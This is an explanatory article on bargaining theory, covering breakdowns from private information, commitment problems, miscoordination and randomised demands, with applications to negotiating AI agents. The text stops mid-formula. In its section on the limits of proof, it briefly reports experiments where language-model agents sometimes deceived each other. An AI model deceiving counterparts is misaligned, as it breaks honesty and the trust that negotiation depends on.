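# Can two negotiating AI agents both rationally reject a deal that would benefit each?

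## What would it mean for two rational agents to refuse a deal both prefer?

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and game theory, studies how parties share a gain they can get only by agreeing. Unions and employers bargain over wages, governments over the terms of trade, and buyers and sellers over the price of a house. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a newer case in which two companies train AI systems separately and then send them to negotiate with each other.

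Negotiations of all these kinds sometimes end without a deal even though some agreement would have left both sides better off. This may seem to require a mistake, because two agents that reasoned correctly would never reject a deal they both preferred to no deal. Nash (1950) took much the same view in *The Bargaining Problem*, the paper that founded the modern theory. He imagined two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed of each other's tastes, and thought it reasonable to assume that they "would simply agree" to the outcome that each should expect. Whether that assumption holds depends on what "rational" and "prefer" mean, and a small example helps to clarify both.

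### Ten units to divide

Agents A and B can divide 10 units of some good between them. If they don't agree on a division, both get nothing. Each wants as many units as possible, values every unit equally and doesn't care what the other gets. Below, 7–3 means 7 units for A and 3 for B.

The disagreement point is what each party gets without a deal. Here it is 0–0, but it need not be zero. If A had an outside offer worth 5 units and B had one worth 6, no division of 10 units could match both offers, and both would be right to walk away. A deal is mutually advantageous if it gives each party more than the disagreement point. A breakdown is a negotiation that ends without a deal even though a mutually advantageous one existed.

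An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can improve it for one party without harming the other. A 4–4 split that throws two units away is mutually advantageous, since each party gets 4 instead of nothing, but it is not Pareto-efficient, because 5–5 is better for both. Every division that uses all ten units is Pareto-efficient, including 10–0, which B has no reason to want.

A bargaining problem is a situation with several efficient deals over which the parties have different preferences. For example, A prefers 7–3 to 5–5 and 5–5 to 3–7, while B has the opposite ranking. Even full knowledge of these rankings does not determine which deal they will reach. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "there is no resting place", because at any division between the extremes at least one party would have taken less rather than lose the deal, and the other party knows it. At 5–5, each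 can say that the other would have settled for 4.

Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, which in the example is 5–5 (5 × 5 = 25, against 7 × 3 = 21). He derived it from a short list of conditions that a solution ought to meet, one of which excludes any outcome that both parties could improve on. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the same solution follows if one replaces this condition with individual rationality, which requires roughly that each party do better than it would with no deal. Both derivations assume agreement, so they specify what a reasonable bargain would be worth to A and B but leave open whether the two will reach one.

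### Right when chosen, bad in the result

Decision theorists usually call an agent rational if it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ (probability of outcome × utility of outcome)

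The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, for an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should therefore take the umbrella, even though leaving it at home would turn out better if the day stayed dry, by 10 to 5.

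The walker's reasoning was sound. The choice was right *ex ante*, given what the walker knew when choosing, but worse than the alternative *ex post*, given what happened.

The same can happen to two agents at once. Suppose A and B must submit written demands at the same time. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. A thinks there is a 75 percent chance that B will ask for 3, a 15 percent chance of 5, and a 10 percent chance of 7. A's sensible options are then as follows.

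| A's demand | Chance that the demands fit | A's expected units |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 5 | 90% | 4.50 |
| 7 | 75% | 5.25 |

A asks for 7. If B has the mirror image of these beliefs, B also asks for 7, so the demands total 14, more than the 10 available, and both get nothing. Ex post, this is wasteful, because splits of 7–3, 5–5 and 3–7 were all available and each would have left both agents better off. But ex ante, each agent made the best choice open to it, knowing there was a one-in-ten chance of this outcome.

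Two agents can both act rationally even though both would have preferred another outcome, because we judge their rationality ex ante and their preference between outcomes ex post. The political scientist James Fearon set up the puzzle of war in these terms in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he called fighting inefficient ex post whenever it does both sides some harm.

The example proves only that such a case is possible. The agents' beliefs are invented and optimistic, since each thought the other would probably settle for 3. The rule of maximising expected utility permits these beliefs, even if a really intelligent agent arguably would not hold them. The rule governs only how an agent acts on its beliefs about the other party, not whether those beliefs are accurate.

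### Strategies, equilibria and commitments

A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game. "Demand 7" is a strategy in the game of written demands. If B makes offers and A answers them, "accept 4 or more, refuse anything less" is a strategy for A.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. Demands of 7 and 3 form one. If B asks for more than 3, the total passes 10 and B gets nothing. If B asks for less, it gets less. The same reasoning applies to A's demand of 7, and to every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10. The game therefore has many equilibria, and in nearly all of them at least one agent would prefer a different deal.

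Two demands of 7 are not an equilibrium. Had A known what B was going to do, A would have asked for 3. This is how the collision escapes a common shortcut in game theory, which is to assume that rational players end up in some equilibrium or other. To play a best reply to what the other party actually does, an agent needs to be right about the other party as well as rational. (Nor does equilibrium guarantee a deal. If both agents demand all 10 units, both get nothing, and neither can do better by changing its own demand alone.)

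Schelling describes a commitment as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", which a bargainer can use to influence the other side's choice. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and must choose between $16,000 and no sale. In the ten-unit example, A might bind itself to refuse anything below 7. If B learns of this in time, B's best reply is to take 3.

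The timing is important. Schelling imagines the parties bargaining by post, with letters that bind the sender on signature but reach the other side only later. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving them committed to incompatible prices. There is then no sale, even though both would have accepted a range of prices.

### A shared veto and a clash of demands

"Both reject the deal" can describe two rather different events.

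In a shared veto, both parties reject the same proposal. Suppose a mediator proposes a 5–5 split and privately asks each agent for a yes or a no, and the deal needs two yeses. If a no ends the negotiation for good, a shared veto is hard to explain. Saying yes never leaves A worse off than saying no, and it leaves A 5 units better off if B also says yes. A would be indifferent only if it were certain that B would refuse. Two rational agents would therefore usually need a reason beyond the deal's own payoffs to veto 5–5. Each may expect better terms in a later round, want a reputation for toughness in other negotiations, or have committed beforehand to refusing.

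When two agents' demands clash, neither turns down a 5–5 split, because neither proposes one. A and B each hold out for 7. Each gives up the 3 units that the other's demand would have left it, in exchange for a chance at 7. This requires no later round or reputation, only the sort of uncertainty shown in the table above.

Clashing commitments can also make both agents refuse a later offer. Suppose A and B have each made a binding commitment, without knowing of the other's, to refuse anything under 7. The mediator then proposes 5–5. Both agents refuse, although both can now see that the alternative is nothing and would take the 5 if they were still free to. This is the most literal case of two agents rejecting a deal that would benefit each. If they chose rationally at all, they did so earlier, when they made the commitments.

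### How this differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known example of rational agents doing badly together is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two robbers, Tanya and Cinque, whom the police hold in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

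Stastny and colleagues contrast games of this type with a bargaining problem called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about which one. The table shows their payoffs for an asymmetric version, next to illustrative numbers for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first number in each pair is the first player's payoff.

| | Both silent / both Bach | First silent, second confesses / Bach, Stravinsky | First confesses, second silent / Stravinsky, Bach | Both confess / both Stravinsky |
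|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Tanya and Cinque both prefer two silences to two confessions, but each is tempted to confess. A contract binding both to silence would solve this problem, and so might a pair of programs that can read each other before acting. The concert-goers face no such temptation, since neither gains from a mismatch, but one wants 4, 1 and the other wants 2, 2. A contract could enforce either outcome equally well, so they would still have to agree on which contract to sign. The ability to bind oneself, which solves the prisoners' problem, also let Schelling's correspondents lock themselves into incompatible prices.

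Agreement is easier in the ten-unit example because it is symmetric. A 5–5 split is the obvious compromise, and many pairs of agents would find it. Stastny and colleagues observe that asymmetric games may have no obvious compromise. In their concert game, the Bach outcome has the larger total payoff (5 against 4), the Stravinsky outcome has the higher minimum payoff (2 against 1), and a public coin toss between the two has the largest product of expected payoffs (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for either concert). A reasonable principle supports each choice, so two agents that each follow a reasonable principle can still fail to agree.

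### Why expected-utility maximisers end up with inefficient outcomes

Three researchers have tried to list every way in which this can come about. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, ask the question about artificial general intelligences, meaning AI systems at least as capable as people across most kinds of task. They define costly conflict as ex post inefficiency, where some other outcome would have been better for every agent involved, and they take rational agents to be maximisers of expected utility. Their list has three main entries:

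- **Private information.** One party knows something about its own values or strength that the other does not, and it cannot or will not reveal it.
- **Inability to commit.** Both parties would like to bind themselves to a deal, but neither can give the other good reason to trust that it will keep its side.
- **Miscoordination.** A good equilibrium is available, but the parties' uncertainty about each other leads them to strategies that do not match.

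The first two come from Fearon's work on war. The third is an addition, because Fearon assumed that the parties reach an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists. In *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe miscoordination as playing strategies that belong to different equilibria. The two demands of 7 fit this description exactly, since A's demand belongs to the 7–3 equilibrium and B's to the 3–7 equilibrium. The paper also separates cases where both parties want the same outcome but fail to coordinate on it from cases where they want different outcomes, and only the latter are bargaining problems.

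The argument that the list is complete works by elimination. If the agents know all the relevant facts about each other, can each make their cooperation conditional on the other's, and can use a joint lottery where necessary, then by a known theorem at least one equilibrium is efficient. So if fully informed agents have no efficient equilibrium, they must lack one of those two abilities. If the agents don't know all the facts, undisclosed private information can rule out an efficient equilibrium. And if an efficient equilibrium exists but the agents still miss it, the cause must be how they choose among strategies.

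Clifton and colleagues call this argument informal, and they set aside a few edge cases that they consider implausible. Two agents might fight over a prize that they can neither divide nor allocate by lottery. They might knowingly settle into a bad equilibrium, as when A and B both demand all 10 units. Or an agent might refuse to cooperate because it fears meeting a counterpart that punishes cooperators. Clifton and colleagues also treat separately an agent so spiteful or unforgiving that it prefers conflict to any settlement the other side could accept. No mutually advantageous deal exists in that case, so its refusal is not a breakdown by the definitions used here. Milder spite still matters because it shrinks the range of deals that both sides prefer to conflict, so a smaller error from any of the three causes can prevent agreement.

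## Can hidden information or unenforceable promises make refusal rational?

In the ten-unit example, the agents failed to agree because each was too optimistic about the other and demanded 7. Agents with accurate beliefs can also miss a good deal if they have private information. The standard example is the sealed-bid sale in Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983).

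### A sale by sealed bids

A seller owns an object worth c to her and v to a potential buyer, so both can gain from a trade whenever v is greater than c. Each knows only their own value, and both know that the other's is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller writes down an asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

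A buyer who values the object at 0.8 does better by bidding less than that. Economists call this shading the bid, and it loses some trades but makes the others cheaper. To find the best bid, suppose that sellers' asking prices are spread evenly over a range that starts at L, and that the buyer raises a bid of b by a tiny amount e.

- The buyer now also trades with sellers who ask between b and b + e. The price in these trades is about b, so each is worth v − b to the buyer.
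- The buyer pays e/2 more in every trade that would have happened anyway, which means every trade with a seller who asks between L and b.

The chance of an extra trade is proportional to e, and the chance of a trade that would have happened anyway is proportional to b − L. At the best bid, the gain from the extra trades equals the loss on the others:

v − b = (b − L)/2, so b = (2v + L)/3

The seller's problem is the mirror image. If H is the highest bid that any buyer makes, her best asking price is (2c + H)/3. The lowest asking price comes from a seller with c = 0, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with v = 1, so H = (2 + L)/3. Solving these two equations gives L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and therefore:

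buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

seller's asking price = 2c/3 + 1/4

Together these rules form a Nash equilibrium. The bid reaches the asking price only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

Suppose the object is worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.6 to the seller. The buyer bids about 0.62, the seller asks 0.65, and there is no sale, although a price of 0.70 would have left each of them 0.10 better off. Neither made a mistake. Against a seller who follows the equilibrium rule, this buyer expects to gain 0.151 by bidding 0.62, but 0.113 by honestly bidding 0.80.

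| Gap between the buyer's and seller's values | Share of all pairs | Average joint gain available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 50.0% | None | No trade, correctly |
| 0 to 1/4 | 21.9% | 0.12 | No trade, a breakdown |
| 1/4 or more | 28.1% | 0.50 | Trade |

The pair therefore misses about 44 percent of the mutually advantageous trades (21.9 out of 50), but only about 16 percent of the possible gains, because the missed trades are the ones with the least to gain. The buyer's and seller's shading adds up to a third of the gap between their values plus 1/6, so the bid reaches the asking price only when the gap is at least 1/4.

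The game has other equilibria, some of them much worse. If every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks 1, nobody trades, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. No equilibrium has a higher average joint gain than the one above, Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two experiments in which people bargained for 50 rounds under these rules, and their bids and asking prices agreed well with that solution. Researchers have since tested language models on the game too.

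### Why a better procedure would not fix it

Perhaps the sealed bids are to blame, and a cleverer procedure would let the buyer and seller make every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can, under the following conditions:

- One buyer and one seller bargain over a single object. Each party's gain is simply the difference between the price and the object's value to that party.
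- Each value is private and independent of the other. The two ranges of possible values overlap, and every value within each range is possible.
- Either party can walk away, so nobody takes part expecting a loss.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the parties trade whenever v is greater than c and never otherwise.

The proof starts with a mediator who asks both parties for their values and then decides whether they trade and at what price. Such a mediator can reproduce any other procedure, including many rounds of haggling, by working out what the parties would have done and imposing the result. So it is enough to show that no mediator can get honest answers and also arrange every worthwhile trade.

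A buyer who values the object at 0.8 could claim to value it at only 0.7. He would then get whatever a 0.7 buyer gets, plus an extra 0.1 each time he trades, since the object is worth that much more to him. To keep buyers honest, the mediator must let their expected gain rise with their value, at a rate equal to their chance of trading. If every worthwhile trade happens, and values are uniform as before, a buyer with value v trades with probability v. His expected gain must then be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. Sellers need another 1/6 by the same reasoning. Together, a buyer and a seller need an expected gain of at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to supply the rest.

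This calculation also explains why the parties miss the small trades in the sealed-bid equilibrium. If they give up every trade with a gap below 1/4, the average amount needed to keep them both honest falls from 1/3 to 9/64, which is exactly as much as the remaining trades create.

The theorem shows that some worthwhile trades must fail, but it doesn't show that any particular pair will fail or that the loss must be large. If the ranges of possible values don't overlap, as when every possible buyer values the object above 0.6 and every possible seller values it below 0.6, a fixed price of 0.6 works every time. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists results in which the loss disappears as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, or in which a third party who can absorb a surplus or deficit makes efficient trade possible. Efficient trade can also be possible if the two parties start as equal co-owners.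 Neither knows whether it will end up buying or selling, so each has less reason to distort its value in one direction. Most importantly for AI agents, the theorem assumes that the parties can lie about their values, so it does not apply if they can prove them.

### Bluffing about strength

The buyer and seller in the sealed-bid game cannot talk to each other, but Fearon's theory of war explains why talking often wouldn't help. In his main example, two states can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for a 50 percent chance of winning it all. War is worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20), so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

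If each side were certain of victory, each would value war at $80 and no split could satisfy both. But Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate of their chances. If the two sides' estimates differ, each side must know something the other doesn't and should doubt its own estimate. They could agree on the odds and find a settlement by sharing what they know, so private information can explain a war only if something also stops them from sharing it.

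Fearon answers that both sides have a reason to bluff. Suppose A demands part of the $100 and B can only accept or fight. A's cost of war is $20. B's cost is $20 with probability 3/4 and $5 with probability 1/4, and only B knows which. B will accept as little as $30 if its cost is $20, but if its cost is $5, it will fight unless it gets at least $45.

| A's demand | What B does | A's expected payoff |
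|---|---|---|
| $55 | Always accepts | $55 |
| $70 | Accepts if its cost is $20, otherwise fights | 0.75 × $70 + 0.25 × $30 = $60 |

A should demand $70 and accept a one-in-four risk of war. If war comes, A will have passed up the chance of a 50–50 split, which both sides would have preferred to fighting. A takes the risk because a three-in-four chance of gaining an extra $15 is worth more than a one-in-four chance of losing $25. In Fearon's more general model, where B's cost of fighting can take any value in a range, A's best demand always carries some risk of war if A's own cost is low enough.

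B could announce that its cost is only $5. But B would gain from saying so even if its cost were $20, because A would lower its demand if it believed the claim. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves that, as long as A does not choose its demand at random, free announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

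A signal of resolve is more believable when a less determined state might not be willing to send it. For example, a state can mobilise troops or stake its leaders' reputation on a threat. But such signals often work because they make war more likely, so they can cause the war they are meant to prevent.

Sometimes a state cannot reveal its strength without losing some of it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan of attack. According to Fearon, the Russians would have had no reason to believe a statement about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining the plan might have ruined it.

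Fearon's evidence is stronger for hidden resolve than for hidden strength. If leaders reasoned as his theory assumes, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes make them less confident of winning. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their views of a rival's willingness to fight. He concluded that errors of reasoning may explain more disagreements about strength than hidden information does. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. The same uncertainty can lead to war or to a settlement, and Gartzke compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

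### Deals that one side will not keep

Two states can know everything about each other and still fight if one of them cannot be trusted to keep a deal. Fearon's clearest example is a shift in power. The numbers below come from a simplified version of his model.

A and B divide $100 a year for two years. War costs each side $20, and the winner takes everything from then on. B would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 percent chance next year, because A will have grown stronger.

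Fighting now is worth $140 to B (80 percent of $200, minus $20) and $20 to A. Both would do better by giving B $75 and A $25 each year, for totals of $150 and $50. But next year a war will be worth only $10 to B (30 percent of $100, minus $20), so A will be able to cut B's share to $10 without provoking one. B can foresee this, so even if A offered it the whole $100 this year, B would expect only $110 in total. That is less than the $140 it expects from war, so B attacks now.

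In Fearon's full model, which has no final year, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the states value the next period compared with the present one. A large shift in power makes an attack more likely, and a high cost of war makes it less likely.

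B attacks because it expects to do badly in a later peace with a stronger A. This doesn't depend on secrets or hostile intentions, and B doesn't expect A to attack it later. A is willing to sign the $75–$25 deal, but it can't commit to keeping it once it is stronger. Fearon thinks that a similar fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, although he doesn't think it was the only cause. Russia might have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. He also points out that a rising state may gain by giving up some of its new strength if doing so removes the other side's reason to attack.

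A large advantage from striking first creates a related problem. Suppose that whoever attacks first in the $100 example has a 75 percent chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, so each would need at least $55 to refrain from attacking. Together they would need $110, but there is only $100 to divide. Both would still prefer a 50–50 split to a war in which they attack at the same time, but neither can trust the other to honor the split.

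### Could AI agents prove what they know?

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) suggests that computer systems could be much better than people at showing others how they work inside and at making binding promises with complicated conditions. AI agents might therefore be able to reveal information and make commitments in ways that states cannot. An agent that could prove its private information would not need to bluff.

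Being able to prove private information can be enough to prevent refusal, because the other side can then draw conclusions from silence. In the earlier example, state A demands either $55 or $70. If B can prove its cost of war, it will do so when the cost is $5, since A will then demand only $55. If B stays silent, A can conclude that the cost is $20 and demand $70. B accepts in both cases, so the risk of war disappears. The argument also works with many possible costs. The type of B with the lowest cost proves it so that A does not mistake it for a type with a higher cost. The type with the next lowest cost then has the same reason to prove its own, and so on until only the type with the highest cost stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

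Unravelling can fail in several ways. If A isn't sure that B can prove anything, A can't conclude from B's silence that B is hiding something. If proof takes time or money, B may stay silent to save them. An agent may also fear that its counterpart will use the information to push for terms that are worse for it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which a party that learns the other's private information would offer only the least the other would accept. In some equilibria, the party that can disclose evidence ends up worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose.

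Disclosure can also expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country that could prove its army's strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. Suppose a strong army would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed territory's value by fighting. The rival thinks the army is probably weak and offers 0.2 of the territory, which is just enough to satisfy a country with a weak army. A country with a strong army expects 0.6 from war, so it refuses and fights. If it admitted the inspectors, the rival would raise the offer to 0.6 but would then attack the weak point, so the country is better off keeping its secret and going to war.

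If the country could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, ordinary disclosure would solve the problem. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper, notes that AI agents may be unable to disclose information so selectively. An agent that has to share its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network whose parts aren't cleanly separated, may reveal far more than the fact it wants to prove.

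### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting agents attach conditions to disclosure. The country could bind itself to admit the inspectors only if the rival has bound itself to offer a strong country 0.7 of the territory and not to exploit the weak point. Both sides then do better than in a war. The strong country gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the rival gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. A weak country can't claim the better terms, because the inspectors would see that its army is weak.

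In the general version, each agent submits a device, a binding set of instructions that can depend on the other agents' devices. If all the devices match an agreed arrangement, they disclose their owners' private information and carry out the deal. If one agent submits something else, the others' devices withhold that information and punish the agent. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome as an equilibrium, provided every agent expects at least as much as it could get while the others punish it. This includes Pareto-efficient outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would otherwise rule out, because agents that can't lie about their private information don't have to be paid to reveal it truthfully.

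The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Agents can make binding conditional commitments, and their devices can respond correctly to one another.
- An agent can prove all its private information. It can stay silent, but it can't prove anything false.
- The agents start with the same correct probabilities for one another's private information, and they can all observe the same random signal.

Even then, the theorem shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists, and the agents could still miss it through miscoordination.

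Conditions of the form "I will disclose if you will" can also be circular. The simplest devices avoid this by cooperating only with specific devices they recognise, but they would then reject a harmless counterpart written slightly differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that simulates its counterparts and cooperates if they cooperate with it. To stop the simulations from continuing forever, the program has a small chance of disclosing and cooperating unconditionally, which makes it slightly exploitable. If that chance is 1 percent, an agent could gain at most about 2 percent of the game's highest payoff by departing from the arrangement.

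Sharing a program can also reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. One proposal is for each agent to place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's code in full, but they can report only the information agreed for release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. No mediator has to judge the deal, but both sides must trust the box and be convinced that the copy they inspect is the same as the agent that will act.

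### The limits of proof

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment abilities their result requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents could see each other's programs and sometimes cooperated, but sometimes still deceived each other.

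Inspecting an agent also reveals less about its owner than about the agent itself. A seller who would accept $600 can instruct her agent to refuse anything below $700. The agent can then truthfully prove that its limit is $700, even though the seller overstated her own limit before the negotiation began. Similarly, an agent might prove that its present code will honour the $75–$25 split next year, but the proof gives little assurance if its owner can replace the code once the balance of power has shifted.

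Even reliable proof may cost more than it saves. In the sealed-bid sale, hidden information costs the pair about 0.026 per negotiation, averaged over all pairs, including those that trade anyway and those with nothing to gain from trading. That is about $26 if the object could be worth up to $1,000. Two agents that had to decide whether to pay for full verification before knowing their values should together spend no more than that. Verification is much easier to justify in disputes like Fearon's, where a breakdown destroys much of what the parties are fighting over.

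If an offer expires in seconds and an inspection takes an hour, the agents have to bargain without the inspection. Deadlines also make silence weaker evidence that an agent is hiding something, because it may have run out of time to prove its claims. The problem is worst when striking first is a large advantage, since an agent that waits for an inspection gives its rival a chance to attack.

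## Why would a rational agent decide by lottery whether to accept?

Two agents can fail to agree even if they know each other's values and could enforce any deal they made. This can happen if they choose their demands at random, as some equilibria of the demand game require. An agent may also accept or reject an offer at random, so that others have less to gain by offering it bad deals.

### Demands chosen at random

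Suppose A and B divide 100 units by written demands under the same rules as before, but each can ask only for 30 or 70. In one equilibrium A asks for 70 and B for 30, and in another they do the reverse. But if A and B are copies of one program, with nothing to tell them apart, they have no way to settle which asks for more. If both make the same demand, either would gain by switching to the other one. So the only equilibrium in which they behave alike is in mixed strategies, where each picks its demand at random with set probabilities.

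An agent is willing to randomise only if both demands are worth the same to it. Let q be the probability that B asks for 30.

- If A asks for 30, the demands always fit, so A expects 30.
- If A asks for 70, the demands fit only when B asks for 30, so A expects 70q.

These are equal when q = 3/7. B must therefore ask for 30 with probability 3/7 and for 70 with probability 4/7, and the same reasoning applies to A.

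| Demands | Probability | Units the pair receives |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 70 | 16/49 (33%) | 0 |
| 70 and 30, either way round | 24/49 (49%) | 100 |
| 30 and 30 | 9/49 (18%) | 60 |

Each agent expects 30 units, which it could have guaranteed by asking for 30. Of the 100 units available, the pair loses about 33 on average to breakdowns and another 7 when both ask for too little.

The equilibrium still holds if the agents may ask for any amount. Against an opponent who randomises in this way, asking for half (50) succeeds only if the opponent asks for 30, so it is worth 50 × 3/7, or about 21. That is less than either of the original demands is worth.

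In the earlier case where both agents demanded 7, both were too optimistic, but here both know they have a 33 percent chance of ending up with nothing. Neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Mixed strategies are odd advice, because an agent that is indifferent between two demands has no reason of its own to pick one with probability 4/7. B's probabilities matter only because they keep A indifferent. Game theorists therefore often interpret these probabilities as beliefs, which means neither agent has to randomize. B may have a definite reason for its demand that A can't see, and 4/7 is then A's accurate estimate of how often an agent like B asks for 70.

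The risk of breakdown rises as the two demands move further apart. Agents that randomise between 40 and 60 clash 11 percent of the time, while agents that randomise between 10 and 90 clash 79 percent of the time. The risk also depends on what happens to units that neither side asks for. *Splitting a Pie* (Connell and Rasmusen, 2021) studies a version in which two compatible demands divide the whole pie in proportion to their size, so two demands of 30 lead to an equal split. This makes asking for 30 more attractive. In equilibrium each agent asks for 70 only 40 percent of the time, they clash 16 percent of the time, and each expects 42 units.

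Connell and Rasmusen also describe equilibria in which each agent picks its demand at random from a whole range. Under the original rule, for instance, each can ask for exactly 30 with probability 3/7 and otherwise choose a number between 30 and 70, with higher numbers more likely. They clash about 25 percent of the time, but each still expects only 30 units because they leave more of the pie unclaimed when they agree.

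These equilibria show that talks can break down even when both agents have accurate beliefs, but not that breakdown is likely. The same game has an equilibrium in which both ask for 50. Even when no equal split is available, a mediator could toss a coin and tell one agent to ask for 70 and the other 30. Neither would gain by disobeying, and each would expect 50 before the toss.

In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) builds the chance of failure into the game. Each party chooses how tough to be. Being tougher gets a party a larger share of any deal but makes a breakdown more likely. In his simplest version, if the parties choose toughness levels x₁ and x₂, the talks fail with probability (x₁ + x₂)/12, and otherwise the first party gets x₁/(x₁ + x₂) of the pie. In equilibrium both choose 3, so they agree only half the time and split the pie equally when they do.

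The 50 percent risk comes from the formula Rasmusen chose for this example, and other formulas bring it close to zero. He also doesn't explain why toughness would cause breakdowns. But his explanation for the equal split is useful. The party with the larger share loses more if the talks fail, so it has less reason to push for more. An agent that receives offers can create a similar pressure by making refusal gradually more likely as offers get worse.

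### Accepting a bad offer some of the time

In the ultimatum game, A proposes a division of 10 units and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, both get nothing. Once A has offered 1 unit, B gets 1 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so accepting looks rational. But if A can predict that B will accept any positive offer, A will offer 1 and keep 9.

B could instead refuse anything below 5. An A that knew this would offer 5. But with a strict threshold, small disagreements about what is fair can cause large losses. If A honestly believed that 4.9 was B's fair share and offered it, both would get nothing.

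An acceptance policy, which gives the probability with which an agent accepts each possible offer, allows for something in between. *Probabilistic Negotiation* adapts to the 10-unit game a policy that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, put forward in a novel. Suppose B thinks that 5–5 is fair, and A makes an offer that would leave A with k units. If B accepts with probability p, A expects pk. B wants this to be less than the 5 units A could have had by making a fair offer:

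pk < 5, so p < 5/k

B therefore divides A's fair share by the amount A would keep, and accepts with a probability just below the result. That probability is just under 5/6 if A offers 4 and keeps 6, and just under 5/9 if A offers 1 and keeps 9. B always accepts an offer of 5 or more.

A simpler policy is to accept an offer of x units with probability x/10. A's expected payoff is then x(10 − x)/10, which is also highest when A offers 5. The table compares the two policies, ignoring the small margin in Yudkowsky's.

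| A's offer | B accepts (Yudkowsky's rule) | B expects | B accepts (x/10 rule) | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 4 | 83% | 3.33 | 40% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 71% | 2.14 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.25 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.56 | 10% | 0.10 |

Both policies encourage A to offer 5, but under the simpler one B rejects half of the fair offers. Under Yudkowsky's, B rejects offers only often enough that A expects less than 5 from offering less, and A's expected loss grows as the offer gets lower. For example, B might accept 4 with probability 0.82 and 3 with probability 0.69, so that A expects 4.92 from the first offer and 4.83 from the second.

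If A has something to fall back on, B has to refuse more often. Let d be what A gets without a deal and f be A's fair share. A's expected payoff is then pk + (1 − p)d, and B needs

p < (f − d)/(k − d)

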